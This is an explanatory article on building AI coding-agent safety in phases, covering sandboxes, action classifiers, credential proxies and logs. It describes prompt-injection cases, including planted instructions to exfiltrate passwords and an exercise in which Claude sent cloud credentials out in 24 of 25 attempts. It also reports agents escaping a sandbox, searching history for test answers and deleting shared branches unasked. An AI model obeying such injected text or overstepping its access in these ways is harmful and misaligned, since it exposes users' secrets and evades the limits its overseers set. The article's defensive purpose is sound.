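# Building AI agent safety in phases: basic functions, guardrails and multi-agent systems

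## What does it mean to build an AI agent's safety in phases?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and stops. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files receipts from a business trip by transcribing each photo, picking out the amount and vendor, and submitting the expense. When the system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent asks whether it may look up the company's expense policy.

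An AI agent takes actions, so it can do damage that a chatbot cannot. Developers limit this risk with guardrails, which in the broad sense are any controls outside the model's own judgment that limit, check or block what an agent does. Building safety in phases means adding these controls at different stages of development rather than all before the first run. In a common plan, the team first gets a single agent working, then adds advanced guardrails, and finally connects several agents. Whether this is prudent depends on what the early agent can access and which controls the team considers advanced.

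### One coding task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a small job. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Before passing the request to the model, the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a long prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folders the agent may write to, rules on when to ask permission, and finally the user's request.

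The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, a request to do one thing. Here the tool call is to run the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which can now use the file's contents. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times until the model produces a message without a tool call, and control returns to the user.

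The model only emits text that names a command. The harness extracts the command and executes it, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, so the model never touches the file itself. Before the command runs, ordinary code can inspect it, ask a person or refuse. The model also keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the entire conversation each time. The user's wishes and the contents of a stranger's file therefore reach the model in one long text. Labels indicate how much weight the model should give each part, but they can't guarantee that it will.

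Definitions of the harness differ. Anthropic defines it as the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines it as the whole layer between model output and external action, separate from the environment of files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts. Liu's definition is more useful for safety because it separates what the team programs from what the agent can reach.

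### Where a guardrail can act

Suppose the README comes from a stranger's project and contains a line telling AI agents to copy the passwords on the computer to a web address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content an agent reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. A guardrail could stop the theft at several points in the loop.

The earliest point is when the agent reads a tool's output. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe in Claude Code scans whatever the tools return. If a passage resembles an attempted hijack, the probe adds a warning before the text reaches the model. The hostile text stays in the prompt, so this defence still depends on the model heeding the warning. A check on the user's request alone would miss the attack, since the user asked only for a diagram. The input guardrails in OpenAI's developer documentation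 page *Guardrails and human review* check only that request. Developers can run them in parallel with the agent to save time or make the agent wait for the result, and OpenAI recommends waiting where the cost or risk of starting is too high.

If the model is tricked, its next output is a tool call that would upload the passwords, and the harness can examine that call before carrying it out. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a simple version in which rules inspect each proposed call and pass it, block it or return a correction, such as a note that a required parameter is missing. After a set number of failed retries, the system permanently blocks the call and alerts a person. Such rules are better at catching malformed or unnecessary calls than deceptive ones.

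The harness can also show the user a permission prompt, which describes the call, such as a file upload, and wait for the user to allow or deny it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but such a high rate suggests approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many prompts.

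A second model, called an action classifier, can take the person's place and allow or block each proposed action. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to catch mistakes and overeager actions, which are steps an agent takes to help with the task but that the user did not authorize. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

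In Anthropic's early tests, a classifier meant to block dangerous actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls (its false-positive rate) and let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions (its false-negative rate). The second figure could easily be several points off because the sample was so small.

Checks on the call can fail, but a sandbox can still limit what the command does. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. If the shell runs in a sandbox without a network connection, the upload fails even if neither the model nor the classifier blocked it. A sandbox may cover less than its users expect. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

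Sandboxes and access rights together determine the blast radius, which is the most damage an action or a compromised agent could do with the access it has. For example, an agent might wipe a database because it believes the database is a test copy. This does little harm if the agent is right, but it is disastrous if the whole company uses that database.

Some controls help only after the agent has acted. A log records which commands ran, and version control, software that keeps earlier states of a project, lets a developer undo an edit. Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier because developers can review those edits later. Liu recommends that institutions ensure that any action that changes something can be interrupted, resumed and reversed. File edits can meet that standard, but sending a password off the machine can't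 be undone.

### Three phases, two readings

In the first phase of the common plan, the team works on the prompt, tools and loop of a single agent until it completes its task reliably. In the second phase, the team adds advanced guardrails. There is no agreed list of these, but injection probes and action classifiers are typical, and the team needs examples of real behaviour to tune them. In the third phase, the team adds an orchestrator, an agent that divides work and delegates the parts to subagents. In an example from OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manager agent receives a request to translate "hello" into three languages and calls a Spanish, a French and an Italian agent.

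The third phase can also undo earlier work. OpenAI warns that input guardrails in its developer kit run only for the first agent in a chain, so a check that was adequate for a single agent may not cover later agents.

The plan does not specify whether the first phase includes basic controls, so it could describe two quite different practices. Under a basics-first plan, the first version already runs in a sandbox, on a copy of the project, without live passwords, with a log and a permission prompt before anything leaves the machine. Only the advanced guardrails come later. Under a capability-first plan, all controls come later, and the first version runs under the developer's own account, with access to every file, saved password and network connection that the developer can reach. The planted line in the README would fail against the basics-first agent because that agent has no network access,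 but only the model's own judgment would keep the capability-first agent from sending the passwords to the attacker.

Part of the confusion comes from the word guardrail. *guardscope* (2026), a paper on which agent actions runtime controls check, uses it for software that screens a model's inputs and outputs against content and safety policies. OpenAI likewise lists access controls separately from guardrails. A team that postpones guardrails in this narrow sense may still have a sandbox from the first day, but the broad sense includes the sandbox, so it would be postponed too. Two engineers can therefore agree to "add guardrails later" while picturing very different first versions.

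A basics-first team also has to decide which controls are basic. One test is minimum viable safety, the smallest set of controls that keeps the worst plausible outcome of a phase tolerable and recoverable. If an agent edits a disposable copy of a project and has no access to the network or passwords, the worst outcome is a ruined copy, and a sandbox with a time limit may be enough. The agent needs far more controls once it can publish code to customers. A phase gate is a condition the agent must meet before it moves between such phases and gets more access, autonomy or users. For example, a team might keep the network closed until the agent has worked through a set of files designed to trick it into uploading data, without attempting an upload.

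### Where the plan comes from

The idea of starting small is older than AI agents. Frank Robinson coined the term "minimum viable product" in 2001, and the entrepreneur Eric Ries helped popularize it. In *Building the Minimum Viable Product*, a talk at Stanford, Ries (2009) describes it as the smallest set of features that gets early customers to respond. He contrasts this approach with two mistakes. Some startups spend years perfecting a product in secret and then discover that nobody wants it, while others release anything at all and are overwhelmed by contradictory opinions. To find the minimum, Ries suggests halving your first estimate three times, shipping the remaining eighth, and adding a missing feature if customers complain about it.

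Ries was talking about features. A team that applies the method to agents can easily treat security as just another feature. Unlike a missing feature, though, a missing safeguard may draw no complaints until it is needed.

OpenAI's guide applies the same idea to agents. It advises teams to "maximize a single agent's capabilities first" and to move to several agents "only when needed", because its customers typically do better with an incremental approach. It also advises them to build guardrails for the risks they have already identified, starting with data privacy and content safety, and to add more as real failures and new vulnerabilities come to light. This advice contains nearly all of the three-phase plan, which could still be read in either sense.

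The rest of the guide clearly favours basics-first. OpenAI calls guardrails "critical at every stage" and wants them coupled with authentication, strict access controls and standard software security. It advises teams to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger a check or a referral to a person. OpenAI considers human intervention especially important early in deployment, and wants a person to oversee sensitive or irreversible actions until confidence in the agent has grown. Under this advice, human control is heaviest in the early phase and lightens later, the reverse of the capability-first order.

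The guide is less helpful on the details of securing a coding agent. Its worked examples are mostly about weather, translation, orders and refunds, where the obvious danger is a wrong answer or a wrong payment. A team whose agent has a shell must work out for itself what strict access controls mean in practice. OpenAI's later tutorial, *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), is firmer on timing. It covers how to make governance part of the core infrastructure "from day one, instead of a launch-time afterthought".

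### Three roadmaps

Three small projects publish the order in which they build things. Normandy is a framework for making agents in the Elixir programming language. The *Roadmap* from smallthinkingmachines covers an AI assistant, and Cruvero's *Temporal Agent Runtime* is a plan for software that keeps agents running through crashes. These are only illustrations, because three small projects are not evidence of general practice and a roadmap is a weaker record than the code itself.

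| Roadmap | First working agent | Several agents | Human approval | Sandbox for code | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normandy | Phases 1–7 | Phase 8 | None listed | None listed | Phase 11 |
| smallthinkingmachines | Phase 0 | None listed | Phase 4.5 | Phase 4.7 | Phases 4.1–4.4 |
| Cruvero | Phase 1 | Phase 5 | Phase 2 | Phase 7E | Phase 9 |

Normandy looks like the most capability-first project. Its developers finished multi-agent coordination in October 2025, but in a copy of the roadmap from April 2026, logging, rate limits and hard stops on spending were all still marked "Not Started". The early phases do include retries and circuit breakers, which cut off a failing service, but these help the agent handle faults and don't prevent it from causing harm. However, Normandy is a framework, and developers who build on it choose the tools and may well sandbox them, so their products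 may have safeguards that the roadmap lacks.

The assistant from smallthinkingmachines began as a "Weekend MVP" with tool calling. Clusters of machines, memory and voice followed, and security came only in phase 4. The roadmap first lists running Python, JavaScript and shell code in phase 4.7, in a sandbox. By then the project already had human approval, which refused requests by default if nobody answered in time. So although the order of phases also resembles capability-first, the roadmap adds this dangerous capability with safeguards in place. The risk in earlier versions depends on what tools they had, which the roadmap does not list.

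Cruvero comes closest to basics-first. The agent planned for phase 1 has three tools, which fetch web pages, do arithmetic and store short notes, and it stops after a fixed number of steps or a fixed time. Human approval follows in phase 2. The Python tool planned for phase 7E has no network access and no permission to write files, but input sanitization and sandboxing for tools in general are not planned until phase 9, about a year into the estimated schedule. Even the three-tool agent carries some risk, because a web page can contain a prompt injection and a request for another page can leak the stored notes in its URL.

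## Why build the working agent first, and when is that a mistake?

All three projects build a working agent before most of its safeguards. A good argument for this order is that nobody knows in advance exactly how a particular agent will fail. A team that writes guardrails before anyone has used the agent has to guess, and wrong guesses block harmless work and let dangerous actions through. The argument is much stronger for some safeguards than for others, and it weakens quickly once the agent can do irreparable damage.

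### What a team learns from real use

Whether a tool call is dangerous depends on what the user wanted. *StepGuard* (2026) analyses all 575 mistakes that an action classifier made on a group of standard tests. Of these, 307 were false alarms, including 134 harmless uses of sensitive tools. For example, deleting files is sensitive, but it is what a developer wants from an agent clearing out old test results. The paper suggests training on more examples of sensitive actions that a user did authorize. Watching people use an agent is an obvious way to collect them.

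Installing a ready-made guardrail doesn't remove the problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, as a check on agents. It caught 85% of the violations in a curated set but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. On both, it wrongly blocked about one in ten harmless cases. A filter for harmful language may miss an instruction to forward an invoice to a new address because the wording can be harmless.

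Observed failures give a team a firmer basis for designing guardrails. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives 15 guardrails from records of coding-agent sessions that went wrong. Reviewers compared runs with and without these guardrails and found that the agent was safer with them in 129 runs. In 100 of those, it still finished all the harmless work. The reviewers also found adverse effects in 32 runs. In most of these, the agent abandoned work it could have done safely, but in seven it did something abnormal that it had not done without the guardrails.

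Knowing the agent's job also helps when designing guardrails. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a baseline guardrail wrongly approved 249 of 2,000 conversation turns. Adding a list of permitted requests reduced this to 99, and revising the list reduced it to 47, with almost no change in the number of turns wrongly blocked. With only a list of forbidden requests, the guardrail did worse than the baseline, wrongly approving 488 turns and more than doubling the number wrongly blocked. Describing an agent's purpose is probably easier than foreseeing everything someone might ask of it.

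Laboratory tests can't fully replace this experience. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and restored limited access. This is evidence only for restricted early use, since OpenAI was already monitoring the model and could withdraw it.

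Guardrails also slow users down, because every needless block or permission prompt interrupts their work. Users who see too many may turn the guardrails off altogether, which leaves them with less protection than lighter controls would have given.

A more commercial argument is that many prototypes never reach users, so careful guardrails for them are wasted effort. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites a RAND study, based on interviews with 65 experts, which concluded that most AI projects fail to reach production, largely for organizational reasons. Costa also cites the statistic people usually quote for this argument, a finding by MIT's Project NANDA that about 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots have no measurable effect on profit. That finding is less relevant because a pilot can have plenty of users and still not raise profits.

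Those organizational reasons partly undercut the argument. Costa, who draws on published studies and experience of deploying AI in companies, thinks that projects stall partly because they lack the access controls, security and monitoring needed before launch. A team that postpones all of these may help cause the failure it expects. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) offers some support from 12 companies. Seven used nothing more autonomous in production than assistants for tasks such as writing and debugging code, and four gave agents bounded tasks such as code review. The deciding factor was whether a company could adequately limit an agent's outputs and its access to information, rather than whether it had a capable agent.

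Teams with deployed agents seem to compromise by putting performance first but limiting what the agents can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners behind 86 systems in pilot or production use. The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security. In the survey, 38% ranked core technical performance as their top development priority, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Yet many of the agents were tightly limited. Some could only read data, some had to pass checks in a sandbox before their changes reached the live system, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One agent investigated faults and wrote bug reports for engineers, but could not change the live system.

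These teams postponed specialized security mechanisms while limiting the damage their agents could do, which is close to the basics-first plan. The sample probably makes this approach look better than it is, because Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and analysed only systems that had reached at least the pilot stage. A team whose agent did serious damage in its first week would probably not be included.

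### What can go wrong in the meantime

Learning from failures is sensible only when the team can tolerate them, and some failures, such as a leak of customers' medical records, are permanent.

Temporary arrangements also tend to last. The technology publisher O'Reilly argued in 2025 that insecure defaults in AI-generated software are hard to detect and even harder to reverse at scale. It gave no figures, but Pan and colleagues report a similar kind of lock-in from their interviews. Teams write prompts and tests to suit one model, a newer model breaks them, and some teams then run the old model alongside the new one. Permissions can become hard to change in the same way. If an agent starts with an administrator's account, people will build scripts that rely on it, and restricting the account later will break those scripts.

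Attackers have no reason to wait until phase two adds guardrails. O'Reilly notes that they were quick to target weaknesses in AI-generated code. A small prototype may attract less attention than a well-known product, but a prompt injection on a public page can reach any agent that reads it, even on the agent's first day.

### Do late fixes cost far more?

Supporters of early safeguards often also argue that software problems become much more expensive to fix the longer they remain. The best-known evidence is a curve that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981, using data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On the curve for large projects, fixing an error at delivery costs about 100 times as much as fixing it in the requirements phase, when a team decides what the software should do. The curve for small projects is flatter.

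Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, but that the ratio is closer to 5 for small, noncritical systems. They added that good architecture can greatly reduce the ratio even in large critical systems, because it confines most fixes to one small module.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers logged their working time in minutes, along with the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. For each review, inspection or test, the researchers divided the time spent by the number of defects found. They then compared defects that arose in the same phase to see whether those removed later had taken longer.

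Errors mostly did not take significantly longer to resolve when they were found later. Those from the requirements phase took a median of 13 minutes each in a requirements review and 24 minutes in system testing, but the times varied so widely that the difference was not statistically significant. For coding errors, the median rose from 10 minutes in code review to 16 in acceptance testing. The only significant increase was for errors from the planning phase, which took 24 minutes in unit testing, three times as long as in a requirements review. Menzies and colleagues also examined nine sources that an earlier paper had cited as evidence that delay has this effect, and found real project data behind only one.

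This is good evidence against a universal law, but late fixes could still be expensive in some settings. The data end before delivery, so they don't cover the period when real users and attackers reach the software. Every team used the Team Software Process, a method designed to catch defects early, and the median project had six people and lasted about two months. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in architecturally complex systems, where an early decision about basic structure can be too expensive to reverse.

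How much rework a late safeguard requires probably depends more on the structure of the agent's harness than on the date. If every tool call passes through one function, a team can add an action classifier there in month six without much rework. But a late sandbox will break many of the agent's network connections if its tools open them from 50 different places in the code. It makes sense to route every tool call through one function from the start, even if that function only writes a log at first.

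Delaying a fix can also do harm beyond any extra work it adds. Correcting a careless permission setting may take ten minutes whether or not data has leaked, but correcting it after a leak doesn't bring the data back.

### Microsoft's security push

Microsoft carried out one of the largest retrofits in early 2002, after a run of security flaws in its products. Windows Server 2003 was already in its verification phase, when the software is functionally complete and outside users test it. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains that the push squeezed work that belonged in several earlier phases into a short period. Teams had to analyse likely threats, review code and test for weaknesses all at once.

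Lipner told CODE Magazine that in the last week of January a handful of trainers taught everyone who contributed to Windows, 8,500 people, to write secure code. On 1 February, those 8,500 people stopped other work and turned to security. Bill Gates publicly put the cost at more than $100 million, according to *What security push?*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that the push significantly affected schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management.

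It seems to have helped. Microsoft issued fewer serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first year than for Windows 2000 in the same period. In two years it issued only one for the new version's web server, for a component not installed by default. Microsoft made these before-and-after comparisons itself, the numbers were small, and Lipner and Howard considered it premature to draw firm conclusions.

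After Microsoft showed that a retrofit was possible, it moved most of the work earlier. It began requiring security activities from the first phase for software that handled personal data, ran in organizations or connected to a network. It exempted some stand-alone programs, such as games for very young children. Deferring security work based on what the software could expose is sensible. Microsoft also kept a late security push, partly to examine old code. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing* calls the age of code the best indicator of how many vulnerabilities it is likely to contain.

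A small agent team has far less code to review than Microsoft had, so adding guardrails later should take much less effort. But the team may not be able to stop all other work for weeks, especially once customers depend on the agent.

### Irreversible choices while a team is still learning

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives a reason for caution when a decision can't be reversed. An owner who leaves land wild can still develop it later, but can't restore it once it has been developed. If the owner may learn more about the land's value in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of average outcomes leaves out. This argument doesn't depend on the cost of repairs, or even on a dislike of risk.

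Suppose a company can send its customer records to an outside AI service now or in a month, and can't recall them once they are sent. Sending them now brings in $1,000 in the first month. After that, the service is equally likely to prove secure, which is worth $10,000, or insecure, which costs $8,000. Sending the records now is therefore worth an average of 1,000 + (0.5 × 10,000) − (0.5 × 8,000) = $2,000. If the company waits a month and learns nothing, it loses the first month's $1,000 and the average falls to $1,000, so it should send the records now.

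Now suppose a security review will settle the question within the month, whether or not the company has sent the records. If the company waits for the result, it can send them only if the service is secure. Waiting is now worth 0.5 × 10,000 = $5,000, and the company should wait.

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives the general point as a two-period model. Let A be the later value of taking the irreversible step and B the later value of not taking it. Someone who waits but learns nothing gets max(E[A], E[B]), the better of the two averages. Someone who waits and learns gets E[max(A, B)], the average of whichever turns out better. This second amount is never smaller, and the difference between the two is the option value, $4,000 in the example. Option value can matter even when the irreversible step looks far better on average. In a partly hypothetical case about land containing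 a wild relative of corn, the expected future benefits of development were about four times those of preservation, yet the calculated option value was $328 million.

An irreversible step can still be the right one. Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as lowering the benefits of acting, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that this reason to delay applies only if waiting will reduce the uncertainty, and that irreversibility comes in many degrees.

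The best reply from the function-first side is that a team can't learn about an agent without running it. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accept a similar argument about land. If only development can provide the information, the case for some development becomes stronger. For example, an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. But Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development is necessary, and exploratory wells may be enough. A team can similarly run an agent in a sandbox with copied data and fake passwords, which reveals many of its mistakes without exposing anything that matters. The team should need real access only to test what the sandbox can't reveal, and only as much as the test requires.

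### A rule for what can wait

These considerations suggest that developers can postpone a safety control if the expected loss during the delay is smaller than the benefit of delaying. The expected loss is the number of sessions during the delay, multiplied by the chance of an accident per session and the loss from one accident.

As an invented example, suppose a team wants to postpone an action classifier for 10 weeks, which would save $8,000 of engineering time. People run the agent 200 times a week, or 2,000 sessions over the delay, and it destroys data in 1 session out of 5,000. Recreating the data costs $50,000 without backups, while restoring it from a backup costs $500.

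| | Without backups | With backups |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents in 10 weeks | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cost of one accident | $50,000 | $500 |
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $200 |
| Accident rate at which waiting stops paying | 1 in 12,500 sessions | 1 in 125 sessions |

The classifier can wait only if the team has backups. The agent is just as accident-prone with backups, but the team can recover from its accidents. Backups reduce the expected loss by $19,800, so the team should set them up first unless they cost more than that.

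The last row is useful because a new team won't know its accident rate. With backups, the team only has to be confident that accidents happen in fewer than 1 session in 125. Without them, it would have to be confident that the rate is below a hundredth of that, which a few weeks of testing can't show. At the assumed rate, the team also has about a two-in-three chance of completing 2,000 sessions without an accident, and it might then wrongly conclude that running without backups was safe.

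The calculation is still too simple. A fairer version would count only the losses that the classifier would have prevented, since it misses some dangerous actions, and would add any extra cost of installing it late. Averages are also a poor guide when a single $50,000 loss could bankrupt the company, even if the average loss is only $20,000.

Attacks fit the model less well than accidents do. The rule assumes a steady rate, but an attacker who finds a working prompt injection can use it repeatedly, so the rate may jump from almost zero to many sessions a day. Backups don't help if the attacker copies the data instead of deleting it.

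Finally, a team may mistakenly count only its own losses. If a leak would cost the team $5,000 and its customers $500,000, the rule should use the total of $505,000, even if the customers never ask to be compensated.

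## What must be in place before an agent first runs code?

In the example of the postponed classifier, the team could wait only because it had backups. An agent that runs code needs several such controls from its first run to keep its failures small enough to learn from. Minimum viable safety is the smallest set of controls that does this. To find that set, a team can assume that the model will eventually issue the worst command available to it, then ask whether it could tolerate the result and repair it.

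Developers can read an ordinary program before they run it, but a coding agent writes its commands as it goes. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), therefore treats the model as an untrusted code generator. This precaution makes sense even for models that usually behave well.

### What can go wrong

Even without an attacker, an agent may delete the wrong folder or install a package whose name differs by one letter from the intended one. *Safety and security for code-executing agents* (Matin, 2025), a talk by a member of OpenAI's Codex team, lists accidents like these alongside deliberate attacks. A team needs to be able to undo such damage and to keep the agent away from anything customers depend on.

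When agents overstep, it is often because they are capable. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions nobody wrote down. Telling an agent what not to do is therefore a weak limit. If the project folder contains a password to the production database, a resourceful agent may use it.

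In a prompt injection, an attacker chooses the command. In Matin's example, a problem report on GitHub, the code-hosting service, contains an instruction for the agent to send the latest code change to an unrelated website. An agent asked to fix the problem has to read the report, so the team can't keep the text away from it.

Attackers can also go through the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code during a controlled exercise. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud passwords, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Limits on files and network connections would have stopped the theft.

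Finally, a misaligned model would pursue goals that its developers did not intend, and it might hide this. A team can't rule out misalignment by watching the agent behave well for a week, so some controls have to sit where the agent can't change them. A log that the agent can edit, or a stop command that the agent itself has to carry out, is of little use against such a model.

Any of the four causes can lead an agent to run the same command. A limit on the agent's environment works even if nobody knows which cause is responsible. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whether by accident or on purpose.

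### No agreed list

There is no agreed minimum, and the published lists differ partly because they address different dangers. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires teams to block network connections except to known destinations, block writes outside the project folder, and stop the agent from changing its own configuration files, wherever they are stored. NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the project folder, keeping secrets away from the agent, running the sandbox in a virtual machine, and rebuilding it regularly so that old files and passwords don't pile up.

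NVIDIA's mandatory list is short because it targets prompt injection. NVIDIA leaves users to deal with harm from inaccurate output, so its guidance doesn't include backups, spending limits or an emergency stop. Matin covers more causes of harm but also lists few controls. He recommends giving the agent its own computer, disabling or limiting its internet access, and having a person review consequential steps and the final changes. Dehghantanha's pre-launch list is the most extensive. It includes the least possible access for every tool, a sandbox with limits on resources and outgoing traffic, logs in storage that reveals tampering, and simulated attacks. Teams are also expected to rehearse an incident and measure how quickly they contain it.

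An older baseline, the Minimum Viable Secure Product checklist, came from Google, Salesforce and other companies in 2021. It covers general business software and includes items such as encrypted connections, logging and backups. An agent's operators need those too, but the checklist predates today's coding agents and was not meant for programs that write their own commands.

All three lists for agents include isolation and restricted network access, so these are the best candidates for a common core. NVIDIA recommends controls on secrets but doesn't require them, which seems too lenient for a first run. Starting an agent without any passwords has little downside, and access is hard to take back later.

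### How a sandbox limits files and network access

The operating system should enforce these two limits, because the harness can't monitor a command once it has started. The harness may approve a script that looks harmless, but the script can then start a second program that the harness would have refused. NVIDIA notes that attackers often use this method. The operating system handles every request to open a file or a connection, so it can refuse requests from either program.

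For example, when Claude Code's sandbox is on and the model generates a command to run a project's tests, Claude Code runs it inside a boundary built with Bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. These tools restrict what a program can reach, and the same restrictions apply to every program the tests start.

By default, the tests can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and the operating system blocks writes elsewhere. The tests also can't edit some files inside the project folder, including Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that Git, the version-control program, runs automatically. Claude Code or Git would later load those files outside the sandbox, so a command that could edit them could give itself more access.

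The tests also have no direct route to the internet. On Linux they run in a separate network namespace, which has no connection to the real network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks their connections by default. On both systems, the tests can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. When they try to contact a website, the proxy checks its name against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. If the domain is new, the user decides whether to allow it, or an action classifier does in auto mode. The proxy still refuses a permitted name that leads only to the user's own machine, because an attacker could otherwise use a harmless-looking name to reach private services there.

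Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that neither limit is enough alone. With only the file limit, a hijacked agent could read an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other computers, and send it to an attacker. This risk is real because Anthropic lets sandboxed commands read most of the computer by default, including files that hold credentials. With only the network limit, the agent could add a command to the file that a terminal runs when it opens. The next time the user opened a terminal, that command would run outside the sandbox with full network access.

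Claude Code needs to ask the user for permission less often when the operating system confines its commands. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, but it shows that a basic control can make an agent faster to work with. A team that delays the sandbox to save time may end up working more slowly.

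The sandbox also has gaps that a team should close before relying on it. It covers shell commands but not Claude Code's file tools or locally run tool servers. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can retry it outside with permission, and a rule that already allows the command grants that permission. A team can turn off both behaviours in the settings, but this is less convenient because Docker and most database clients don't work inside the sandbox.

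An allowed domain can also permit more than the team intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its proxy allowed them. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could exploit this by planting a file that contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed the flaw by rejecting requests that don't carry the session's own token, and it now treats allowing a domain as giving the agent permission to use every function behind it.

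### Keeping credentials outside

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove who is making a request. An agent often needs to use a credential but rarely needs to see it. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment recommends placing a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends a request without the credential, and the proxy adds it before forwarding the request to the outside service.

The cloud version of Claude Code does this for Git. It runs each session in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. When the agent uploads its changes, the Git program in the virtual machine logs in to Anthropic's proxy with a short-lived credential valid only for that session. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, for example that the upload goes only to the branch the user configured. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards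 the request. According to Anthropic, the GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine. An attacker who broke into the session would find only the temporary credential, which doesn't give direct access to the user's GitHub account.

How much this helps depends on the proxy's rules. The check on the branch limits the damage an agent can do. Without such checks, a proxy that attached an administrator's token to any request would keep the token secret but still give the agent all of an administrator's powers.

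On a developer's own machine, Claude Code can do something similar by giving commands a placeholder instead of a password. The proxy substitutes the real value only for chosen destinations. Users have to set this up and name each credential themselves, since Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Codex's cloud version is simpler. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, secrets are available only while the environment is being prepared, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work.

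The simplest approach for a first run is to give the agent no credentials and add one when a task fails for lack of it. NVIDIA recommends tokens that expire quickly and cover only the current task.

### Making damage reversible, visible and limited

An agent in a good sandbox can still ruin whatever the sandbox contains, so test and production systems need to be separate. Naming one database "test" doesn't protect production if the same password opens both. The agent's environment should have no credential for production and no network route to it, and the test database should hold invented records or a copy without personal details. Some agents have confused the two systems, and this separation keeps an agent that does so from reaching production.

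The team also needs a way to undo the agent's changes. Git can restore earlier versions of files, but only versions that someone has committed, and an agent with enough access can delete that history. Codex therefore makes the folder that holds the history read-only, and OpenAI advises developers to commit often and start the agent with no uncommitted changes. Another option is an overlay file system, which records the agent's changes in a separate layer that a developer can inspect and then apply or discard.

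Databases and cloud storage need snapshots, which are complete copies from one moment, stored where the agent can't delete them. Delayed deletion is a cheaper safeguard for some data. A delete command only hides a record, and a separate process removes it later, for example after 30 days. Cowork lets users share a folder in a mode that permits reading and writing but not deleting. This doesn't replace a snapshot, because an agent that can write to a file may be able to overwrite its contents.

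The team needs logs from the first day so that it can find out what an agent did. Ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed, but they don't show what the user had asked for. OpenAI (2026) combines them with Codex's own logs, which can include the request, the tool calls, the approvals and the connections that the network proxy blocked. Codex exports these logs only if someone turns the feature on. Dehghantanha recommends sending logs to another machine and storing them so that nobody can alter old entries without leaving a trace. The logs also need protection because prompts can contain source code and private data.

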